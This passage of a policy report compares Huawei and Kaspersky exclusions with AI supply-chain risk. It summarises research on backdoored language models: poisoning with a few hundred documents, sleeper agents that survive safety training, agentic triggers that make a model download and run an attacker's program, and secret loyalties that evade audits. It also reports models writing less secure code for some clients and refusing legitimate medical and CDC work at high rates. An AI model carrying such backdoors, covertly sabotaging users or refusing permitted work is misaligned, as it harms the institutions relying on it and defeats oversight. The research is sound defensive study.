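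Huawei later made progress. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the company supplied eight product builds in 2020 that met the NCSC's standard for matching, and promised to do the same for all the carrier products it sold in Britain. But the Board saw no overall improvement in the software's quality that year. A match shows only that inspectors are judging the right program, and the Board had warned in 2019 that it is no assurance of quality or security.

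### Removing Huawei from networks

In January 2020 the British government, which still thought it could manage the risk, decided to keep Huawei out of the core of 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the access network, which connects devices to phone masts. In May the United States cut Huawei off from products based on American semiconductor technology. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), published that July, the NCSC found that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain around alternatives in which the agency lacked confidence, and that the agency could no longer guarantee the security of future equipment. The earlier "limited assurance" had depended on knowing the equipment well, and inspectors would have had to learn the redesigned products almost from scratch.

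British ministers therefore banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The stated reason was that sanctions by the US, an ally, had made Huawei's equipment harder to trust, not that Huawei had committed any new misconduct. The sanctions also disrupted the inspections, and Huawei had to transfer the evaluation centre to a separate company that was not on the US sanctions list to keep it running. Politics probably played a part too, since Conservative MPs were pressing for faster removal.

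Ministers were less strict about full-fibre broadband. They advised operators to phase out purchases of new Huawei equipment over a period they expected to last no more than two years. They wanted the change to be gradual to avoid leaving operators with a single supplier. Oliver Dowden, the responsible minister, estimated that the decisions on Huawei could delay 5G by two to three years and add £2 billion to its cost, according to The Canary, a British news site. He blamed the shortage of alternatives on a "global market failure".

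American carriers have found it slow and expensive to remove equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. Congress set up a programme to reimburse them for replacing it. The US telecoms regulator's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (FCC, 2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress first provided only $1.9 billion, and did not authorise the regulator to borrow the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. Most recipients had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in December according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others had received extensions. The carriers in the programme have no more than two million customers each, and fewer engineers to spare than a national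 operator.

The European Union has not yet agreed on a common rule, so national governments still decide whom to exclude. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act to deal with what it calls non-technical risks. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that these include the likelihood that a foreign country will influence a supplier to disrupt a service or conceal vulnerabilities in a product. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) explains that the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and classify the suppliers that country controls as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, and operators in critical sectors might have to remove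 equipment they had bought lawfully.

Telecoms companies and member states both objected. In October the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing the equipment could drain the funds for building 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese state has an interest in the outcome, but the American figures make the warning plausible. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that member states had dropped the power to designate whole countries by early December. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

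### Kaspersky's access and Russia's power over it

Antivirus software needs more access than almost any other program. It has to be able to inspect every file to catch a malicious one, so it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. Because new malware keeps appearing, the supplier must keep sending signatures, which are patterns for recognising it. When the software finds a suspicious file, it may also send details back to the supplier for analysis. A spy would want much the same abilities, and Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, compared an attacker who exploits antivirus software to a thief with a security guard's master key.

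In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. An official later gave Congress three reasons: some Kaspersky executives had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law allowed intelligence agencies to compel the company's help, and antivirus software had broad access to the systems it ran on. The company's loyalty hardly mattered, since an expert had testified that Russia could gain access without any "willful complicity" on Kaspersky's part. DHS gave Kaspersky about two months to respond and promised a final decision by mid-December, around the time removal was due to begin. (Anthropic, by contrast, received notice only after Hegseth had made his determination.) In November, Congress passed a broader ban, which the President signed in December, barring every federal agency from using any Kaspersky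 product or service from October 2018.

Kaspersky challenged both measures in court. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on 30 November 2018. The judges asked whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to a protective purpose that Congress must have meant to punish it. They did not ask whether Russia had ever misused the software. Judge Tatel weighed the "not insignificant probability" of a breach together with the damage it could do, and wrote that Congress need not wait for threats to cause "empirically provable consequences". He also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the products, and that everyone else could still buy them.

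The ruling is a weaker precedent for officials than for legislators. The court was reviewing an Act of Congress and owed Congress considerable latitude. It used the hearing record to establish what Congress had heard, without deciding whether any of it was true. The court did not review the DHS order at all, because striking it down would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute remained in force. An official who excludes a supplier under § 4713 lacks these protections and must make written findings that a court can examine.

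### Transparency centres, the 2024 ban and UltraAV

Kaspersky responded to suspicion by setting up transparency centres, where governments and business customers can examine its source code and updates, and by moving the storage of threat data from North American users to Switzerland. The Commerce Department still banned its antivirus and cyber security software from the US market in June 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) treated the quality of the software as irrelevant, because even excellent antivirus software could give Russia a means of doing harm.

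Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Inspecting the source code in a transparency centre does not reveal what the FSB will ask for next year, or prevent the company from withholding malware signatures from a chosen customer. Commerce Department officials rejected Kaspersky's offer to change its American staffing and operations because employees in Russia would still have had access. They gave little weight to its data policies, which its leaders could change at will. The decision came almost three years after the Justice Department's referral, and Kaspersky responded to the preliminary findings in writing.

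The ban stopped new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September, after which the software would have missed more and more new malware. Kaspersky arranged for an American company, Pango Group, to take over its US customers, who numbered nearly a million according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. From mid-September, Kaspersky's software on Windows machines removed itself and installed Pango's product, UltraAV. heise online's *Kaspersky customers in the USA are automatically switched to UltraAV* reported that paying Windows users did not have to do anything, and that some users of the free version got only a notice inside the program.

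Kaspersky said it had emailed customers about two weeks earlier, and Pango argued that a manual process would have left many people unprotected. But SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reported that users woke up to an unfamiliar program and complained that they couldn't stop the switch once it began. Some said that UltraAV reinstalled itself after they removed it. SecurityWeek also reported that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), told users that Kaspersky had had "total control of your machine". He was right about the power of the update channel, which had replaced one company's software with another's on a huge number of computers. But the episode isn't evidence of spying, and Kaspersky was working to a deadline that the US government had set.

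### What officials had to prove

Neither government had to prove that anyone had misused the products.

| Decision | What officials had to establish | Public evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| British removal of Huawei from 5G, 2020 | A security risk that inspection could no longer manage | None; the NCSC attributed the defects it knew of to poor engineering |
| DHS order on Kaspersky, 2017 | A "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk | None conclusive, by Kaspersky's account of officials' testimony |
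| Act of Congress on Kaspersky, 2017 | Nothing, provided the law was protective and not a punishment | The court did not require any |
| Commerce Department ban on Kaspersky, 2024 | An "undue or unacceptable" risk | The published findings describe what Russia could do; a fuller appendix is confidential |

The entry on the DHS order relies on the complaint that Kaspersky Lab filed in 2018, and the company had an incentive to present the testimony in its own favour. In October 2017, newspapers had reported that Russian spies used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the NSA. Kaspersky denied helping the spies.

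When a successful attack might leave no trace, officials can reasonably act without proof of misuse, but they need other evidence to judge how likely an attack is. For Huawei, British officials had a long list of defects that their inspectors had found. For Kaspersky, American officials could point to Russia's record of cyberattacks and to laws that bound the company. Without either kind of evidence, officials judging any product are relying on suspicion alone.

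### How AI models compare

British inspectors spent years trying to confirm that the software running on Huawei's equipment matched the source code they had reviewed. A bank that runs an open-weight model can quickly confirm that the weights in use are the ones it tested by computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file. But nobody can read billions of weights the way an inspector in Banbury could read Huawei's source code and spot a default password. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and training software. To repeat the matching test used on Huawei's software, an inspector would have to train the model again, at enormous cost and probably with slightly different results. Inspectors therefore have to judge a model mainly by its behaviour, as government testers have begun to do with Chinese models. A bank that uses a hosted model knows less about it than Britain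 knew about Huawei's equipment.

The provider of a hosted model can change it as freely as Kaspersky could change its software. A model that drafts letters receives only the text people give it, but an agent that can run commands on a hospital's servers has some of the access that made antivirus software so worrying. The hospital chooses the agent's permissions, whereas antivirus software needs deep access to work. Withheld updates also matter less for a model than for antivirus software, which soon starts missing new malware without fresh signatures. A model in an isolated deployment will go on drafting letters for years, even if its knowledge grows stale and better models appear elsewhere. Such a deployment resembles a telecom network, where the operator runs the equipment and decides when to install new software.

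An adversary state has almost the same legal leverage over a model hosted in its territory as over Huawei or Kaspersky. It could demand the prompts or order the provider to alter answers for particular customers. The state loses this leverage once an institution downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines, although anything hidden in the file before the download remains there. Relying on an American model also makes a European hospital dependent on US export and sanctions policy. Britain learned from the chip sanctions that an ally's decision can undermine a product from a third country. The EU's original draft would technically have allowed the Commission to designate any non-EU country, as Kitson notes, although China was widely seen as the target.

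Replacing a model is easier than replacing a phone mast and harder than replacing antivirus software. Kaspersky's customers changed products in less than two weeks, while American carriers have spent years replacing equipment in their networks. A developer can often switch an application to a different model in an afternoon, but the institution must then rewrite instructions that suited the old model, repeat its tests and seek any approvals again. The Pentagon allowed its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. Excluding a supplier removes one risk but can increase dependence on the others. If a regulator bans one of a bank's three model providers, for example, the bank becomes more dependent on the other two. As with Britain's exception for fibre broadband, officials need to know who the remaining suppliers are before they decide.

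### Whether a domestic provider is different

Critics of the Claude designation argue that a domestic provider with published terms differs from Huawei and Kaspersky. Quartz pointed out that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, under statutes that Congress wrote to counter foreign adversaries. Kaspersky's intentions did not matter because Russia had a motive for harm and the legal power to use the company. When no hostile state can direct a supplier, a prediction of sabotage has to rest on the supplier's own motives, and Judge Lin found no basis for predicting sabotage by Anthropic. The US government can also subpoena an American company and prosecute its staff, which it could not easily do to engineers in Moscow. Officials feared that Huawei or Kaspersky would act secretly, whereas Anthropic put its two restrictions in the contract.

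Britain's July 2020 decision to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks is the best precedent for defenders of the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. Huawei had done nothing new. Britain acted because publicly announced US sanctions meant it could no longer get the assurance it wanted about the equipment. Defenders can argue that the Pentagon likewise cannot get the assurance it wants about the next version of Claude. But Britain already classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, had a decade of inspection reports to go on, and still gave operators more than seven years to remove the equipment.

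A foreign attack can also come through a domestic supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter several US federal agencies. SolarWinds was a victim too, and its terms did not protect the agencies that installed the update. Likewise, an American provider's good faith would do little to protect a hospital if someone had tampered with the model before delivery.

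## Hidden backdoors in model weights

An attacker can hide harmful behaviour in an AI model without adding any code, by influencing what the model learns. The resulting file of numbers looks like any other model's. By contrast, the spies who tampered with SolarWinds' updates had to add program code, which investigators could read once they knew where to look.

### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

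A backdoor is behaviour that someone created on purpose, hid from the people who rely on the model, and tied to a trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a date, a file name or a fact about the user. Suppose a bank uses a model to check invoices. The model flags suspicious ones correctly, except that it approves any invoice containing a certain reference number. The bank could test the model on ten thousand past invoices and see nothing wrong if none of them contained that number.

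Other faults share some of these marks.

| Fault | Deliberate? | Concealed? | Needs a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug, such as wrong doses for patients weighed in pounds | No | No, though it may go unnoticed | Often |
| Bias, such as harsher credit scores for one district | Usually not | Usually not | No, it affects ordinary requests |
| Jailbreak, in which a user's wording gets a model past its own limits | Only on the user's part | No, since nobody planted it | Yes, but the user has to find it |
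| Open refusal | Yes | No | Yes, a forbidden subject |

Jailbreaks and backdoors are easy to confuse because special wording can trigger both. In a jailbreak, the user exploits a weakness that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is a weakness created in advance by someone who already knows the wording that triggers it.

Some hidden behaviours have no fixed trigger phrase. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a spectrum from simple backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation when an opportunity arises. A procurement assistant with a secret loyalty might favour one supplier only when two bids are close, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary judgement.

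Institutions can observe what a model does but not why. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that behaviour that looks like a backdoor can come from innocent failures as well as malicious tampering.

### Who could plant one

Parties other than the provider could also plant a backdoor. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, providers train a model on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Such an attacker needs no access to the provider's computers, and no provider has enough staff to read everything it collects.

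Providers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should behave. They often buy these examples from outside contractors, so a contractor's employee, or a spy who gets a job there, could add malicious ones. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this route is than on poisoning web pages. The provider's own staff could do the same, on their own initiative or on a government's orders.

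An intruder on the provider's servers might alter a model's weights after training. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, train it a little further and publish the result under a similar name. The French technology site Developpez reported, in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, that a researcher spent less than $100 to give an open-weight model a backdoor that could run an attacker's code or steal data. A bank can detect an altered copy by comparing its checksum with the original's.

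A company can also inherit a backdoor from a supplier further up the chain. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). A company that adapts an open model starts from the original weights, including any backdoor in them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, warned that companies can download, adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. A hospital may therefore not know whose model its American software uses.

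However, a model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, does not always inherit all of the original's behavior. Albergotti describes a test in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or whitewashes some political subjects. CTGT asked the models 152 pairs of questions, and the new model did not share the original's censorship. The test covered only one pair of models, and CTGT did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The censorship was also easy to observe, so the test is weak evidence about a trigger that nobody has found.

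An honest provider can deliver a compromised model if its training data includes poisoned web pages. Vetting the provider's owners and staff reduces the risk from insiders but does little to prevent this kind of attack.

### Experiments with planted backdoors

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who planted backdoors to study them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training, which is meant to make a model behave well, often failed to remove an existing backdoor. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it, can hide a backdoor without removing it. Hubinger's team added the backdoors after pretraining, so the study did not show that an outsider who could only publish web pages could plant one.

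In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the pretraining study mentioned above. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

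One hundred poisoned documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the same holds for bigger models, collecting more text does not protect a provider. It may even help an attacker by offering more places to plant the documents.

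When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish, which was close to harmless. A nurse would notice gibberish from an assistant at once and ask a colleague, although an automated system that suddenly produced it could still cause trouble. Anthropic stressed in its summary that the study covered simple backdoors and "low-stakes behaviors". A second test, which taught a model to switch from English to German, gave a similar pattern, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

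The researchers also tested fine-tuning, this time with a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study that planted backdoors using 250 documents did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

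A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Working with Anthropic, they pretrained three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), poisoning at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish.

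The backdoor survived the clean training. It worked best when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on the target's own computers, so an attacker would not need to plant it. With this trigger, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rate for a single try may be much lower, but an agent that works all day gets many tries. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. Without any trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

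A share of 0.1% here means about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents in the 2025 study contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still ran the command occasionally. An attacker with about as much text as the 2025 study used could therefore sometimes plant a lasting harmful behaviour, at least in a small model.

Lamerton and Roger studied what someone who controls fine-tuning could do. They used versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of the right kind. At every size, the models showed this behaviour in about 70% of the conversations where they were meant to. They showed it in at most 2.5%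 of conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about did not detect the behaviour.

The loyalty was harder to install than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the main training set for the loyalty had about 60,000 conversations. So a subtle loyalty is more plausibly the work of a provider, an insider or a company that adapts someone else's model than of a stranger posting on the web.

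All these models are small by current standards. The largest model pretrained in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were easier to compromise, and the 2024 study also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Size alone is therefore no reason to expect a model to be safe. But big providers may filter their data better than these researchers did, and nobody outside those companies knows how much that helps.

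### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The hardest real case to classify is DeepSeek-R1, which has no planted trigger as far as anyone knows. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of the model in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The company ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, whom the code was for. It sent each task in 121 wordings, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then scored how secure the code was. That model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample that a person had also checked.

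Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt contained no sensitive detail, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In one follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur group and left its administration page open to anyone. A fan site for a football club also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

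The Tibet figure could partly be luck. Each wording produced 250 answers, so the increase amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs, and it is the largest that CrowdStrike reports from a long list of wordings. Several related subjects had the same effect, which is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, but did not have enough information to determine the cause. It tentatively suggested that training the model to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association may then have spread to unrelated work such as programming. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

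The insecure code is probably not a backdoor by the definition above. It depends on a trigger, although the trigger only makes insecure code more likely. But it was probably not deliberate, and DeepSeek cannot have concealed something it did not know about.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a full plan. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", which is misleading because nobody can operate it from outside. DeepSeek probably intended the model to avoid the subject, but users can see a refusal and switch to another model.

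### Later tests on Chinese coding models

Two studies in 2026 looked for a similar effect with customers more relevant to Western institutions. The American defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude, for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). When the prompt described the user as working for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The effect was much smaller for two of the other Chinese models and absent for the last, Kimi K2.5, while Claude's code became more secure.

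Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models, repeatedly asked a version of Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service, changing only the sentence that named the client. It then attacked the programs, which is a better test than asking another model to score them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the programs for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

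Neither company found proof of intent, and both have something to gain from alarming results. Booz Allen used its findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Hirundo published a modified version of Qwen3-Coder along with its results. Those results cover a single task, which Hirundo chose because the gap was clearest there. By the start of November, nobody appeared to have repeated the test. Together, the three studies make it fairly likely that some models write worse code for some customers, but they provide little evidence about why.

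### Whether intent matters to the institution

A flaw in a hospital's software that lets an attacker steal patient records harms patients equally whether it was deliberate or accidental. A hospital that uses a model to write software should therefore review the code for serious flaws, whatever their origin. Even at its best, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code about one time in five.

Intent changes what the hospital should expect next. Someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can wait for the worst moment to use it. Nobody is waiting to use an accidental flaw, although anyone who reads about it can try to exploit it. The flaw in DeepSeek-R1 would also be of little use to an attacker, because it makes mistakes more likely without giving anyone reliable access to the hospital's systems. Accidental flaws are also easier to find, and the three companies found one by repeatedly asking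 ordinary questions. Nobody had tried to hide the effect, whereas a competent attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to guess.

A provider that learns of an accidental flaw has every reason to fix it, but one that planted a backdoor may hide the next one better. The difference also matters legally for a US agency, because an accidental flaw does not fit § 3252 well.

An institution can therefore ignore intent when it decides whether a model is safe enough for a task, because waiting for proof of sabotage would leave it running insecure code. It can consider intent when it decides whether to keep dealing with the supplier, so that it doesn't treat every unexplained pattern as sabotage and exclude companies for poor training.

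### No documented case from a major provider

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor that a major provider planted in a released model. US officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing information, but Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that this had "never been established with any solid evidence". Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises a Rest of World article that reached the same conclusion about the major Chinese models. The public evidence against American providers is no stronger, and the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic referred only to possible backdoors.

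Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told the business news site KrASIA that planting a backdoor is "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance. According to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, he also thought that current models have trouble reliably retaining a backdoor's trigger. Experiments by Hu and colleagues weaken that argument, because their largest model kept its trigger through every later stage of training.

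The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, since a good backdoor would be hard to find and its owner might not have used it yet. But a major provider would take a considerable risk by planting one. It can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, and researchers with better tools may examine the same file years later. If they found a backdoor, the company could lose most of its foreign customers. These deterrents don't apply to an outsider who poisons web pages or uploads an altered copy of someone else's model, and such an outsider can act cheaply and perhaps anonymously. For most banks and hospitals, an outsider is probably a likelier source of a backdoor than the company that trained the model. A defence ministry has more reason than they do to worry about the provider as well, because a foreign state might consider access to military systems worth the risk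 of exposure.

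## Refusals and use restrictions set by the provider

A provider can also limit a model openly. Staff at a public health agency may find that a model won't discuss a pathogen they study, and a ministry may sign a contract that forbids something the law allows. These limits come from different layers of the service, and an institution can do different things about each, though people tend to call them all "guardrails".

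### Four kinds of restriction

Providers train their models to decline some requests. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it, including one that an institution downloads. Providers often publish the principles behind this training, but institutions can rarely predict from them how the model will treat a borderline request. An institution can find out by running its own past requests through the model, and the results stay valid until the weights change. The institution can sometimes get around a trained refusal by rewording its instructions, and it can also retrain the model if it holds the weights.

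An institution can test a filter in the same way, but only whoever operates the filter can switch it off. If the provider operates it, the provider can also tighten it overnight and make the test results out of date.

Suspending an account stops every request, however harmless. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Use-Restriction Carve-Out*, a third-party commentary on Anthropic's usage policy, warns that violations can lead to throttling, suspension or permanent termination without notice. It adds that users of an app built on Claude can lose access because the app's developer broke the policy. A hospital could therefore lose its assistant because its software vendor broke the policy, even if the hospital's own staff followed every rule.

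A contract may forbid a use that the software would carry out. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, allow customers to use the service only in line with Anthropic's usage policy. Staff can violate such a term without seeing an error message, but doing so puts their institution in breach of contract.

| Restriction | Can the institution foresee it? | Can it test for it? | Can it override it? |
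|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | In outline | Yes, until the weights change | Sometimes, by rewording; by retraining if it holds the weights |
| Block by a filter | In outline, if the provider describes the filter | Yes, until someone changes the filter | Only if it runs the filter or obtains an exemption |
| Suspension of the account | It can read the grounds but not predict the decision | No | No; it needs another supplier or its own copy |
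| Contract term that software does not enforce | Yes, apart from disputes over wording | No, since the model may comply | Technically yes, but in breach of contract |

### The CDC's refused prompts and Claude Gov

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Staff at a public health agency have to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model built for the general public can't easily distinguish them from other users.

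According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise. An email from the company's contract talks with the Pentagon described the problem as "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

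This episode supports both sides in the later litigation. It shows that Anthropic's restrictions can stop official work, and the D.C. Circuit counted such failures in the government's favour. It also shows that Anthropic would fix a refusal once a legitimate customer complained. But the CDC depended on the provider's cooperation to get its function back, and an agency in the middle of an outbreak might not have time to wait.

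The Pentagon used Claude Gov rather than the commercial version of Claude. Commercial Claude has trained refusals, safeguards that can intervene during use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was purely contractual, so an analyst there could have used Claude Gov for a purpose the policy prohibited, and no filter would have blocked the request and Anthropic's staff would not have noticed. The model might still have refused, because Claude Gov keeps at least some of the training that shapes the commercial version.

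### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to accept that phrase without its two exceptions. OpenAI nevertheless listed three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

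OpenAI planned to enforce these limits mainly through its control of the service. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI runs the safety software around them. It said it kept "full discretion" over that software and could update its classifiers, which sort requests by risk. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

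| | Claude Gov under Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Most government work, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions that refer largely to existing law |
| Filter that can block a request | None | Run and updated by OpenAI |
| Provider's view of how the customer uses the model | None directly | Enough, by OpenAI's account, to verify that its limits hold |
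| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software |

Suppose a military planner makes a lawful request that comes close to one of these limits. Anthropic's contract may prohibit it, but nothing outside the model would stop it. OpenAI's contract probably allows it, but a classifier may mistake it for a forbidden request, and the planner can't turn the classifier off. OpenAI therefore has more practical power over a request in progress, although Anthropic claimed the broader contractual right. The fear in Michael's memorandum was that a provider might interfere with a model during an operation, and OpenAI's arrangement leaves the Pentagon more exposed to that risk.

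OpenAI's power to block requests may matter less because it had accepted the Pentagon's general rule, so its classifiers should rarely block something the Pentagon wants. They could still block lawful work by mistake, and the clauses OpenAI published do not make clear what the Pentagon could do if that kept happening. OpenAI may also have overstated its control, since it wrote the account to reassure people who worried about military uses of its models. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater". If he was right, the software will rarely obstruct the Pentagon and will not prevent much misuse.

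OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Refusal rates vary so much by subject that a model's average is of little use for predicting the rate in any one department. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted only outright refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so a clinic's language can affect the refusal rate as well as its specialty.

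*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any of them. Claude Fable 5 refused three conversations, all involving diseases such as Alzheimer's. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Both models refused again when the researchers repeated the requests.

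Other medical tests found far higher refusal rates for Fable 5. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions with fixed correct answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while its two predecessors and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. On a rare-disease test that asked for ten diagnoses based on a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and the other three models refused none.

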